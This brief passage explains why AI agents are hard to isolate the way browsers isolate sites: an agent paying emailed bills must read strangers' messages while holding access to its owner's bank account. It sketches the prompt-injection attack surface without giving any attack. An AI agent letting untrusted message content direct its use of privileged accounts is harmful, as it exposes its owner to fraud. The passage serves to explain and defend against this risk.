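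A browser can keep a bank's page apart from a stranger's page because neither needs the other's data. But an agent asked to pay the bills that arrived by email has to read strangers' messages and then use its owner's bank account.
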